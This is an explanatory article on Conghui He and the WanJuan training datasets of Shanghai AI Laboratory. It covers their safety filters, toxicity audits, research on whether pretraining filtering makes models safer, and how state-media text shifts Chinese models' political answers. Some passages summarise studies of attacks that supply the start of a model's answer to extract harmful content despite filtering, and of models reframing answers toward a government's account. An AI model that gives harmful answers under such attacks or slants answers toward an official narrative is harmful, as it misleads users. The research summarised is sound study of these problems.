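# Conghui He on safety filtering and value alignment of training data for Chinese language models

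## Who is Conghui He, and what has the researcher said about training data?

Conghui He (何聪辉) is a computer scientist at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which develops the InternLM family of language models. The researcher leads OpenDataLab, the laboratory's group for datasets and data tools. The group prepares InternLM's training text and publishes open datasets under the name WanJuan (书生·万卷). Anyone who prepares training text, in any country, has to decide what to leave out, such as pornography, abuse and personal data. Chinese law also requires generative AI services to uphold the core socialist values, an official list of twelve.

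Evidence of Conghui He's views comes from personal statements, papers with many co-authors and the laboratory's announcements, which deserve different weights. Conghui He reports more than 200 papers, so authorship of any one paper is weak evidence of personal conviction. The personal statements are fewer and mostly concern data quality and access to data.

### How a language model learns from its corpus

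A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through a very large body of text, called the corpus. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this guess with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual token becomes a little more probable. For a text of tokens x₁, …, x_T, training lowers the quantity

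L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all positions t. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds about 0.69 to the total. If it gave 0.01, the position adds about 4.6. Over trillions of positions the model picks up grammar, facts and habits of argument, because all of them help with prediction.

The formula does not distinguish true text from false, or decent text from abusive. If web forums in the corpus regularly follow a group's name with an insult, the model lowers its total by predicting the insult. A page that occurs a hundred times in the corpus also influences the model far more than a page that occurs once, which is one reason data teams remove duplicates. Choosing a corpus therefore shapes how the model behaves, whether or not the people choosing have values in mind.

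In data-stage value alignment, a developer deliberately shapes a model's values by choosing its pretraining data. One common method is safety filtering, in which the developer removes documents it judges harmful and masks personal data in the rest. The developer can also add texts that express the values it favours. Post-training instead adjusts the model after pretraining. People write good example answers or rank the model's own, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

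Each approach has drawbacks that the other avoids. Developers can revise post-training relatively quickly, but the model keeps much of what it learned earlier, and a cleverly worded request or some extra training can bring it out again. Filtering keeps the material from the model, but developers must filter documents before they know what users will ask, so they may discard a medical page along with pornography, or a history of a massacre along with incitement to one. If they regret the choice, they must train again on the missing text. Filtering is also less visible, because a user can see a refusal but a gap in the corpus usually goes unnoticed.

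### From earthquake simulation to training data

Conghui He worked in supercomputing before moving to language models. According to the researcher's curriculum vitae of March 2024, He did a doctorate at Tsinghua University from 2013 to 2018, simulating earthquakes on the Sunway TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer. A major obstacle was memory bandwidth, the rate at which a machine can move data between its memory and its processors. He introduced a way to compress data as the simulation ran, which doubled the size of the problems the machine could handle and improved performance by 24%. The work won the 2017 Gordon Bell Prize, the highest award in high-performance computing.

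Conghui He then started Plato, a system for analysing the network of links between users, at WeChat, Tencent's messaging service. It cut some computations from days to minutes and used 70–90% less memory than a popular alternative. In 2019, Conghui He moved to the AI company SenseTime and led more than 70 engineers there. Their work included cleaning and deduplicating trillions of tokens of training text, drawn from over 10 petabytes of raw data. In all of these jobs, the practical difficulty was the volume of data and the resources needed to process it, which probably explains why Conghui He's later statements on AI focus on formats, duplication and efficiency.

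Conghui He's post at the Shanghai laboratory began in 2021 as a joint appointment. The laboratory announced the OpenDataLab platform as a core project of its open-source programme at the 2022 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai, according to OpenDataLab's Chinese profile. The platform has since grown to more than 7,700 datasets and 140,000 registered users, according to OpenDataLab's *Faculty & Researchers*. The group describes its field as data-centric AI, which means improving models more through their data than their design. OpenDataLab also says it has been deeply involved in major national projects and has helped bring InternLM and the image-and-text models InternVL to the top international level.

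Conghui He led a team of over 30 researchers and engineers for InternLM. The curriculum vitae describes their task as "data collection, cleaning, standardization, and balancing". According to a later figure on Conghui He's personal homepage, the pipeline for InternLM and InternVL turned 100 petabytes of raw data into 70 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is about 280 terabytes, or less than 0.3% of the raw volume. Images, page markup and duplicates probably explain much of the difference. The two totals don't show how much safety filters removed.

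Conghui He rarely mentions safety when presenting this work. In the curriculum vitae, the researcher recommends WanJuan for its "rigorous cleansing and deduplication" and for improving a model's knowledge, reasoning and generalization. The word "safe" appears there only in the title of a paper on WanJuan-CC, an English web dataset. Conghui He was the paper's corresponding author. OpenDataLab's team page lists the preparation of pretraining data among Conghui He's research interests, but not safety or alignment. The same page lists "safety validation" under a colleague, Bin Wang, as one of several data processes to automate.

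### The homepage essays

Conghui He makes a personal case for the importance of data in three short, undated essays on the homepage. At least one was written after February 2025, because it discusses Grok 3, a model that the American company xAI released that month. The list of talks on the same page runs to March 2026.

In "The Data Bottleneck No One Talks About", Conghui He argues that the field has learned to scale up computing power and now faces a harder problem with data. The researcher writes that most human knowledge sits in scientific papers, legal documents, financial reports and medical records, many of them PDFs, scans or handwritten notes, "locked in formats that AI cannot read". Conghui He also writes in the homepage introduction that the real bottleneck "isn't algorithms or compute — it's data". The remedy is to convert more documents into usable text, as the group's tool MinerU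 does.

This is an argument for adding text to training data, while safety filtering removes it. Conghui He's team does both, but the essay contains no rule for deciding which recovered documents to exclude from training.

In the essay "The ROI of Data Over Architecture", Conghui He argues that "raw compute has diminishing returns" and that improving data offers the best return on investment until someone finds a fundamentally better model design. The essay contrasts Grok 3 with DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. xAI used 200,000 processors for Grok 3 and, by the essay's account, gained 10%. Conghui He writes that DeepSeek reached comparable results at a fraction of the cost through reinforcement learning and data distillation (training on the outputs of another model).

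The example supports a narrower claim than the essay's title suggests. Conghui He does not name the test on which Grok 3 gained 10%. DeepSeek applied its reinforcement learning after pretraining, so the comparison is evidence that clever training can substitute for computing power, and only indirect evidence about the pretraining corpus. The conclusion also favours the kind of work Conghui He's team does, though that is no reason to think it wrong.

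The remaining essay, "Why We Open-Sourced MinerU", explains the decision to give the tool away "not out of idealism, but out of strategy". Conghui He compares data infrastructure to roads: "the more people use them, the more valuable they become". A document converter can become an industry standard if it is open, rather than serving only the company that made it. As proof, Conghui He cites the 300,000 developers who adopted MinerU within a year.

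Conghui He does not draw this conclusion, but the comparison implies that developers who train on a published corpus also adopt its creators' decisions about what to remove. By March 2024 Conghui He was reporting over 140,000 downloads of WanJuan. A filtering rule in such a dataset can therefore influence the values of models whose makers never chose the rule and may not know of it.

None of the three essays discusses safety, values or regulation, or contains the phrase "mainstream values" (主流价值观), a Chinese expression for values that state and society endorse. This is weak evidence that He is indifferent to these subjects, since the essays are brief and appear on a page that also advertises jobs and awards. But nobody can cite them for He's views on political filtering or on aligning a corpus with official values.

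Co-authored papers make the same argument. Conghui He, Wei Li and colleagues wrote in *OpenDataLab* (2024) that progress in AI depends on the quality and accessibility of data, and that the obstacles are scattered sources and incompatible formats. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026), by Bin Wang, Tianyao He and colleagues, lists Conghui He last among more than 40 authors and provides some experimental support from document conversion. The team found that leading models of different designs and sizes made highly similar errors on the same difficult samples, and inferred that the models share defects in their training data. The inference is reasonable, although some samples may be hard for any model, whatever its training data. The finding is about accuracy in reading documents and does not show whether a cleaner corpus makes a model safer.

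### Talks and interviews

Conghui He has also spoken about data at conferences and to the press. The homepage, the curriculum vitae and OpenDataLab's team page together yield this list:

| Date | Occasion | Title or stated theme |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Tutorial at CVPR, a computer vision conference, Vancouver | "OpenDataLab: The Next-Generation Open Dataset Platform" |
| October 2023 | Tutorial at ICCV, another vision conference, Paris | "An Introduction to OpenDataLab" |
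| February 2025 | Global Developer Pioneer Conference, Shanghai | Pujiang AI Ecosystem Forum |
| 2025 | Published dialogue with Conghui He | "From DeepSeek's Perspective on Data Importance" |
| July 2025 | Keynote at the WAIC corpus forum, Shanghai | "MinerU2: Intelligent Engine from Heterogeneous Data to AI-Ready" |
| August 2025 | Invited talk at CSML 2025, Beijing | No title given |
| March 2026 | National Leadership Development Program, Beijing | AI and data |
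| Undated | Report on a professional forum | "How to Define Good Data?" |

No title or theme in the list refers to safety, values or regulation. The talks may still have covered these subjects, and some of the events would have given room for them. WAIC, for example, which the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission dates to July 26–28, 2025, was also a high-level meeting on global AI governance, and an action plan on that subject was released there. Conghui He's announced keynote topic at the conference was converting mixed documents into text that models can use.

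The February 2025 conference, which drew over 40,000 developers (Xinmin, 2025), had a different emphasis, with open-source software prominent. DeepSeek released another of its tools that month. The published dialogue uses DeepSeek as an example, and its full title refers to achieving great results at minimal cost. That is close to the argument of the essay on return on investment, so the dialogue and the essay may well share an origin.

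"How to Define Good Data?" is the title closest to the question of values, because other Chinese writers include values in their definitions of good data. A Tsinghua University Press textbook chapter on collecting and cleaning training data, *训练数据的采集与清洗*, lists six dimensions for assessing a dataset: content quality, technical measures, coverage of subjects, compliance, timeliness and size. Compliance includes lawful copyright, protection of privacy and "correct value orientation" (正确的价值导向). By that definition, a corpus with the wrong values is defective, as is one full of duplicates.

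Conghui He's belief in the importance of data is common in China. In *Breaking through “data bottleneck” of AI large models*, Li, Feng and Huang (2025) judged the country's corpora inadequate in quantity and quality, and proposed a national platform to run them. The management scholar Chen Qiang argued in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* that building better corpora "from the input end" can promote the healthy growth of AI, according to Tongji SEM's *Chen Qiang* (2024), a notice from Tongji University's management school. In essays, Conghui He starts from a similar diagnosis but proposes document conversion, better data and open tools as remedies.

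## How do the WanJuan datasets remove unsafe text, and how well does it work?

The papers published with the WanJuan datasets describe in some detail what the team removed and how, unlike Conghui He's essays. Conghui He had between eight and 25 co-authors on each paper.

### WanJuan 1.0

Shanghai AI Laboratory released WanJuan 1.0 in August 2023. Its text portion has more than 600 million documents in Chinese and English, about 97% of them web pages. The paper on the dataset, *WanJuan* (Conghui He, Jin and colleagues, 2023), describes how the team cleaned the text. They first applied format rules, which deleted, for example, documents of fewer than three sentences and paragraphs with leftover JavaScript code.

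Next came duplicates. The team estimated how similar documents were and deleted those that scored above 0.8. The method, MinHash, treats each document as a set of short overlapping runs of tokens. The similarity of documents A and B is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. Two pages that share 750 of 900 distinct runs score 0.83, so one of them goes. Comparing every pair in full would take far too long. MinHash instead gives each document a short numerical signature, and the proportion of matching entries in two signatures approximates J.

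The team filtered for safety only after that. It used a tool called FastText to train separate Chinese and English classifiers to find pornography, violence, gambling, attacks and other toxic themes. A FastText classifier roughly averages numerical representations of the words in a document. This takes little enough computation to run on hundreds of millions of pages, but it mostly ignores word order, so a news report about a stabbing may score much like a threat. Further classifiers removed advertising and machine-generated junk.

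The authors give no removal rate for any of these steps and no accuracy figure for the classifiers in either language. Other developers have published more about their Chinese filters. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, describes a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, including Chinese, and the data used to train it. The developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024) presents a Chinese corpus with a toxicity score for every text, so users can choose their own cut-off.

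In an outside audit, *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open Chinese corpora. They trained a tokenizer on a sample of each corpus to find common phrases, since a tokenizer joins characters that often occur together. A language model then used web searches to help sort the phrases into normal content and five kinds of pollution. In WanJuan, 0.75% of tokens were polluted, compared with 83.38% in OSCAR and 25.41% in mC4, two large multilingual web collections. Four corpora were cleaner than WanJuan, and the cleanest had 0.50% polluted tokens.

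WanJuan had the smallest share of adult content of all 11 corpora, at 0.04%. Its share of gambling content was 0.15%, higher than in five of the others, even though its classifiers also targeted gambling. The pornography filter therefore looks more effective than the gambling filter, although the choice of sources and the format rules may partly explain the result. The auditors did not cover toxicity or political bias because, they say, those usually depend on whole sentences.

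### Blocklists and classifiers in WanJuan-CC

The laboratory followed in February 2024 with WanJuan-CC, an English dataset made from Common Crawl, the free public archive of web pages. Conghui He is one of the paper's four corresponding authors. *WanJuan-CC* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate safety stage with two blocklists and two classifiers. This stage deleted every document that any of the four marked as unsafe.

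One blocklist has about 13 million web domains and the other has 36,289 words. The word list leaves out words that might delete too much. The word "breast" appears both on pornographic sites and on pages about cancer, and a word list cannot distinguish the two. Word lists also miss some unsafe text. Zhang and colleagues cite 菲律宾 ("Philippines") and 申博 ("apply for a PhD"), which are harmless separately but together name a gambling brand. They also found that the vocabulary of adult and gambling sites changes quickly, so a fixed list goes out of date.

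The classifiers were meant to catch unsafe text that the cautious word list missed. Both use BERT, a language model that represents each word based on the words around it and needs more computation than FastText. For toxicity, the team trained BERT on comments from a competition on Kaggle, a data-science website. The team counted a comment as toxic if it had at least one of six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate.

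For the pornography classifier, the team took 100,000 pages from domains on a public list of pornographic sites and 100,000 other pages. Checking the labels with an automated service left 60,000 examples, some of which the team set aside for people to label as a test set. Jin and colleagues say they will report how well the two classifiers performed, but the paper contains no such figures.

Finally, the team masked personal data in the remaining documents. It wrote search patterns for IP addresses, passport numbers, GPS locations, email addresses, phone numbers, identity card numbers, bank accounts and postal addresses, and replaced each match with a placeholder. Such patterns can find a phone number in a standard format, but they cannot find a paragraph that identifies someone by details such as job, village and illness.

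The laboratory used much the same filters for its own models. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024), whose many authors include Conghui He, gives the same sizes for both blocklists and the same source for the toxicity classifier. Chinese web pages made up about 19% of the InternLM2 corpus by volume, but the report describes no separate toxicity classifier for Chinese.

### How much text the filters removed

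Jin and colleagues report what share of documents each stage removed. The table applies their percentages to 10,000 pages from Common Crawl.

| Stage | Effect | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting English text | keeps 52.6% | 5,260 |
| Format rules | remove 37.8% | 3,272 |
| Deduplication | removes 90.2% | 321 |
| Safety filtering | removes 14.3% | 275 |
| Quality filtering | removes about 50% | about 137 |

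The authors put the final share at 1.48%, or 148 pages, so quality filtering must have removed nearer 46% than 50%.

Safety filtering removed 46 of the original 10,000 pages, while deduplication removed about 2,950. But those 46 were 14.3% of the pages that reached the safety stage, and without the filter most of them might have gone on to the next stage. The researchers don't report how much each of the four filters removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers caught much that the blocklists missed. They also don't estimate how many of the removed pages were harmless.

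### Is the resulting text cleaner?

To test the result, the team randomly sampled 100,000 documents each from WanJuan-CC and two other English datasets, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They scored the documents with the Perspective API, an online service that rates text from 0 to 1 on qualities such as toxicity.

| Measure (lower is cleaner) | RefinedWeb | RedPajama | WanJuan-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.48 | 4.02 | 3.45 |
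| Sexually explicit | 2.42 | 2.19 | 1.28 |
| Profanity | 2.88 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Insult | 2.39 | 2.16 | 1.83 |
| Threat | 1.19 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Identity attack | 1.14 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

These figures are areas under a curve. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, the team computed p(t), the percentage of documents that scored above t, and then measured the area under p(t). A document with a score of 0.3 counts at every threshold below 0.3 and at none above, so it contributes in proportion to its score. The area is therefore roughly 100 times the mean score:

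area = ∫₀¹ p(t) dt ≈ 100 × mean score.

The average toxicity score was thus about 0.035 in WanJuan-CC, 0.040 in RedPajama and 0.045 in RefinedWeb. WanJuan-CC's average was 14% below RedPajama's and 23% below RefinedWeb's. The gap was much wider for sexually explicit text, at 42% and 47%. But an average doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A dataset in which every page scores 0.01 has the same average as one in which 1% of pages score 1 and the rest score 0, though the second contains far worse material.

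WanJuan-CC had the lowest figure on all seven measures, but safety filtering may not be the only reason. The team also ran its advertisement and fluency classifiers before the test, and these may have removed abusive or pornographic pages. The other two datasets provide weak evidence for this. According to Jin and colleagues, RedPajama used a quality classifier but no safety filter, while RefinedWeb used blocklists but no quality classifier. RedPajama still had the lower figure on five of the seven measures, though the datasets differ in other ways too. The team could have isolated the effect of the safety stage by scoring samples from before and after it, since it had both sets of documents.

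The test and the filter also share some origins. Jigsaw, a Google unit, developed the Perspective API and supplied the Kaggle comments used for the toxicity classifier. The pornography classifier is linked more closely to the test. Cai and colleagues state that the team labelled its training examples for InternLM2 with the Perspective API, which was probably also the unnamed service in the WanJuan-CC paper. If so, the team trained a filter to agree with Perspective and then used Perspective to grade the result. This matters most for sexually explicit text, where the improvement was largest. An earlier paper, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), used a separate classifier to filter a model's outputs so that Perspective would not both filter and grade them.

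### Models trained on the filtered text

Jin and colleagues also trained language models from scratch on WanJuan-CC and on RefinedWeb. They compared the smaller pair, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (lower is better). The WanJuan-CC model did slightly better on books (12.34 against 12.56), web text (11.86 against 11.96) and Wikipedia (8.68 against 8.81), and clearly better on simple children's stories (5.78 against 6.15).

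The larger models had 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of training text. The team compared them on six standard tests:

| Test | WanJuan-CC | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 62.22 | 58.65 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 71.83 | 70.44 |
| SuperGLUE (general language understanding) | 44.46 | 41.86 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 57.54 | 55.33 |
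| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 58.12 | 60.71 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 74.21 | 74.92 |

Models trained on WanJuan-CC scored higher on four tests and lower on HellaSwag and PIQA, with an average gain of about one point. The loss on HellaSwag was about as large as the gain on SuperGLUE. The results suggest that the cleaning process as a whole did not broadly harm the models' abilities. They don't show whether the models were safer, because the team did not test the models' output for toxicity, sexual content or leaked personal data.

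### WanJuanSiLu and Meta-rater

The laboratory extended the series in January 2025 with WanJuanSiLu, which has more than 300 billion tokens in Thai, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese. Conghui He is again a corresponding author of the paper, *WanJuanSiLu*. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) kept the domain blocklist but chose sensitive words more systematically. They measured how rare each word was across documents and how densely it occurred within them, then had language and content-safety specialists review the words in context. They then used a multilingual classifier to detect pornography, gambling, drugs and violence.

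This time the authors published the classifier's error rates. It caught 72% of harmful samples and passed 93.9% of benign ones, and 58.9% of the samples it flagged were harmful. The authors call this good performance, but how well the classifier works in practice depends on how common harmful text is. The published rates imply that roughly 11% of the test samples were harmful, whereas the team's manual check of the corpus found about 4.5%.

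If the same error rates held for 10,000 documents, 450 of them harmful, the classifier would catch 324 of the harmful documents and miss 126. It would also flag about 580 of the 9,550 harmless documents, so nearly two of every three documents it removed would be harmless. That is a considerable loss for languages with little text, and it may affect health advice or crime reporting most. The blocklists would change these numbers somewhat.

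Yu and colleagues report a single retention figure for safety filtering and sorting by theme, which together reduce the remaining share of the original data from 0.7% to 0.4%. They tested the cleaned data by training Llama 3.1 8B further on it. The model's perplexity fell and its results on a multilingual mathematics test improved. As with WanJuan-CC, they did not test the safety of the model's answers.

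Later in 2025, Conghui He was the corresponding author of *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on choosing training data for quality. It introduced scores for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, and combined them with 21 existing measures. To decide how much weight to give each measure, the researchers chose weights at random, used them to select training text, trained a small model on that text and measured its prediction error. They repeated this 256 times, fitted a statistical model to predict the error from the weights, and picked the weights with the lowest predicted error.

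With this method, a model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 47.01 on a set of tests, against 43.78 with randomly chosen text, and a model with 7.2 billion parameters averaged 55.24, against 52.12. But "cleanliness" here means correct formatting and little noise, such as links and advertisements. The researchers reused WanJuan-CC's advertisement and fluency classifiers but left out its toxicity and pornography classifiers. Even if they had included a safety score, their procedure would have weighted it by how much it helped prediction, and an abusive but fluent page may help prediction a lot.

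### Does filtering pretraining data make a model safer?

Developers still routinely filter for safety. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports removing explicit content and personal data before pretraining and adding safety-focused post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but also cites high costs, errors and the difficulty of judging harm without context, especially across languages. Recent experiments suggest that the benefit depends on what a developer wants to remove.

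The best evidence for filtering concerns dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. Their strongest filter deleted about 8% of pretraining documents, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

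O'Brien and colleagues do not expect the same benefit for toxic language. They suspect that developers can filter out precise technical knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, but that a model needs no such knowledge to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests. Most of what the WanJuan filters target, such as insults, threats and pornography, seems closer to toxic language than to technical knowledge.

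Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that some toxic text can help. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a clean web corpus, adding varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The model trained with 10% toxic data scored 49.50 out of 100 for toxicity on one benchmark, compared with 41.40 for the model trained only on clean text. But when the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to discourage toxicity, even a weak adjustment lowered the first model's score to 16.25, while the clean model's score fell only to 36.30. They argue that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities.

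These were small models, and the benefit shrank when toxic text exceeded 10%. The result also depends on correcting the model in post-training, and the publishers of an open dataset like WanJuan-CC cannot know whether the people who train on it will do that. A developer who releases a model straight after pretraining would be better off with the cleaner text.

A different objection is that models can work out harmful answers from harmless text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using invented facts about drugs and their effects. They kept statements that a drug causes heart failure, since a patient may need the warning, but removed text that answered the reverse question of which drug causes heart failure. The trained model could often answer that question anyway, and attacks that supplied the start of its answer succeeded 30.6% of the time. Removing every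 mention of harmful effects cut the attack success rate to nearly zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%.

The researchers got better results when they kept the warnings and inserted short safety judgments throughout the training text. Attacks of the same kind then succeeded 7.6% of the time, and accuracy was 75%. The model was tiny and its world very simple, so the exact figures won't carry over to a real corpus, but the experiment shows how a filter can remove all the text it targets and still leave a model able to give the harmful answer.

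To find out whether WanJuan's safety filters have this weakness, researchers would need to train one model on text from before the safety stage and another on text from after it, with the same quality filtering and post-training, and compare what the models write. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* did something similar in 2021, training models on versions of a web corpus filtered at different toxicity thresholds and measuring the toxicity of their outputs. None of the three WanJuan papers includes such a comparison.

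## What does "value alignment" mean in these datasets, and does it cover politics?

In the WanJuan 1.0 paper, value alignment means little more than safety filtering. Conghui He and colleagues list "value alignment (filtering out pornography, violence, and bias)" among their contributions and say they achieved it with algorithms and manual checks. They say the methods section will cover collection, cleaning and value alignment, but it has no separate step for values. Text counts as "value-aligned" if it passes the format rules, deduplication and classifiers.

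The definition includes bias and manual checks, but the authors describe classifiers only for several toxic themes, not for bias. They also don't say who did the manual checks, how many documents the checkers read or what instructions they followed. The omission of bias matters most for politics, because the word can mean prejudice against a group or departure from a preferred version of events. The definition lists bias beside pornography and violence, which suggests it means prejudice. Neither this paper nor the one on WanJuan-CC names politically sensitive content as something to remove, and it is unclear whether the filters removed any.

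### "Mainstream Chinese values"

SourcePulse's *WanJuan1.0*, a third-party summary of the dataset's code repository, gives a broader description, which includes "alignment with mainstream Chinese values" through algorithmic and manual evaluation. The summary is in English and does not quote Conghui He. SourcePulse probably took the phrase from the laboratory's own repository page, but the original Chinese wording is unconfirmed, as is whether the August 2023 launch notice used it. At best the phrase is the laboratory's description of its product, so it cannot be quoted as Conghui He's own view.

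Both descriptions mention algorithms and human checks, so they may refer to one process, which the laboratory described in neutral terms to international researchers and in more official terms at home. The team may also have run further checks that it left out of the paper. According to SourcePulse, the first release was on August 14, 2023, and a "security upgrade" with further cleaning followed on October 20. The paper dates from August, so it does not cover anything the team removed in October.

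### Choosing the sources

A developer can also shape a model's values by choosing whose text to collect. WanJuan 1.0 includes these Chinese sources, among others:

| Source | Items | Size (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 220 million | 505.1 |
| Legal texts | 8 million | 35.3 |
| News text, labelled "ChinaNews" | 7 million | 20.0 |
| Textbooks | 454,000 | 2.2 |
| Image-text documents from "self-media" | 10 million | 107.4 |
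| Image-text documents from "authoritative media" | 2 million | 10.7 |
| Image-text documents from Wikipedia | 882,000 | 7.2 |
| Video from China Media Group and Shanghai Media Group | about 1,000 | 916.7 |

China Media Group is the national state broadcaster, and Shanghai Media Group belongs to the city's government. Conghui He and colleagues explain the choice by saying that the footage was good, so they concentrated on cleaning the text and image-text data. They also describe the image-text documents as coming from official sources, but by their own figures, self-media (accounts run by individuals and small publishers) supplied 53.4% of those documents and authoritative media only 5.3%.

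The authors don't claim that these sources affect a model's values, but it is a plausible inference, because a state broadcaster decides which events to cover and in what tone, and a model trained on its output learns to predict both. The video is probably less important than its size, 916.7 GB, suggests. One example in the paper, a report on the basketball player Yao Ming's election to the Hall of Fame, lasts 2 minutes 47 seconds and takes up 156 MB. At that rate, the whole collection would last about 270 hours, and its transcript would probably take up less than 20 MB.

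The 20 GB of news text matters more for a language model. It makes up about 3.4% of the Chinese text by volume and 2.9% by number of documents. The authors don't say which outlets it came from.

### Did the team filter political text?

The strongest reason to suspect that the filters cover politics is that outsiders cannot inspect them. The WanJuan-CC paper gives the size of its word list but not the words. A politician's name or the address of a dissident forum could be on one of the team's blocklists without the paper mentioning it. The WanJuan 1.0 paper ends its list of classifier targets with "other toxic themes", which could also include political content.

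Some evidence suggests that the team did not remove all political text. They included news and law, which are hard to separate from politics. For the later WanJuanSiLu dataset, Yu and colleagues list politics among the themes they used to sort documents, so they evidently kept some political text in those five languages. This evidence doesn't rule out a narrower filter against particular people, events or opinions.

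The outside audit by Zhang and colleagues did not cover political bias, so it does not help here. Its method also starts from common phrases in a corpus, so it would need a comparison text to show which phrases a filter had removed.

Anyone could make such a comparison with the image-text documents from Wikipedia, because complete copies of Chinese Wikipedia are public. The WanJuan team describes no safety classifier for this part of the dataset. If articles on the 1989 Tiananmen protests or Taiwan's presidents were missing far more often than similar articles on other subjects, that would be strong evidence of a political filter. The comparison would have to account for the team's stated rules, such as its reliance on articles' header images.

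The Chinese web pages are harder to test because websites in China delete much sensitive material themselves, often before a crawler can copy it. A low count of a dissident's name in WanJuan would therefore not show whether the laboratory removed the text or never had it.

### How state media in training data affects answers

Text that the state has written or promoted can also enter a corpus without any decision by the developer. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured how much of it was in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large multilingual web corpus. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. Their project page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains the matching. The researchers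 split each document into overlapping runs of five words and represented it as a vector of those runs. The similarity of two documents with vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

A document matched if its similarity to any of the state articles was at least 0.2. For two documents of equal length with no repeated runs, a similarity of 0.2 means they share a fifth of their runs.

About 3.1 million of the 189.5 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned plenums of the party's Central Committee, about 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. Other sites had presumably copied the rest, so a developer who blocked all of those domains would still collect most of this text.

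Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted only pages on state outlets' own websites. These made up about 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, another web corpus. The two results agree fairly well, because 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. If WanJuan's "ChinaNews" documents all come from state outlets, its choice of sources gives it more than ten times FineWeb-2's proportion of such pages, even before counting any in its web text.

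To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text. They trained three versions, one on government-scripted articles, one on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and one on a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then gave each version ordinary post-training in English, asked it 144 questions about China, and compared its answers with those of the original model.

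After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other texts also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, while the model trained on the same number of ordinary web pages answered that it is an autocratic state.

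The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative part, because it shows a difference even when the subject is roughly the same. The size of the effect is less certain for a model like InternLM, because InternLM was trained on a large Chinese corpus throughout, while Llama 2 was trained on the new articles at the end of its pretraining, with little other Chinese text to balance them. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 but acknowledge that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. They did not examine WanJuan.

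A study of finished models includes one from the Shanghai laboratory. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, gave nine image-and-text models pictures and questions on subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan and the 1989 protests. Seven models were Chinese, including InternVL3-8B. Another AI model judged whether each answer advanced the Chinese government's official account:

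| Models | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 18.7% | 7.1% |
| Other models | 6.4% | 1.6% |

The effect of language was consistent across all nine models. The difference between Chinese and other models was less certain. It was about 3.2-fold using one AI judge and 1.6-fold using another, and it was not statistically significant at the level of individual models after correction for multiple tests. Both judges also missed more than half of the cases that human experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher.

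Non-Chinese models' answers also moved towards the official account when the question was in Chinese, although no Chinese laboratory had chosen their training data. So if a model trained on WanJuan favours the government, that alone is poor evidence of a political filter. The cause could be the Chinese web, the choice of news sources or post-training, and Yang and colleagues did not try to separate these for InternVL3.

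### Writing the values down

Other Chinese projects state openly which values they want a model to learn. *CVC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents the Chinese Values Corpus, which has 257,609 short rules about right and wrong conduct. Its framework is the 12 core socialist values, which the researchers divided into 50 narrower ones with help from experts.

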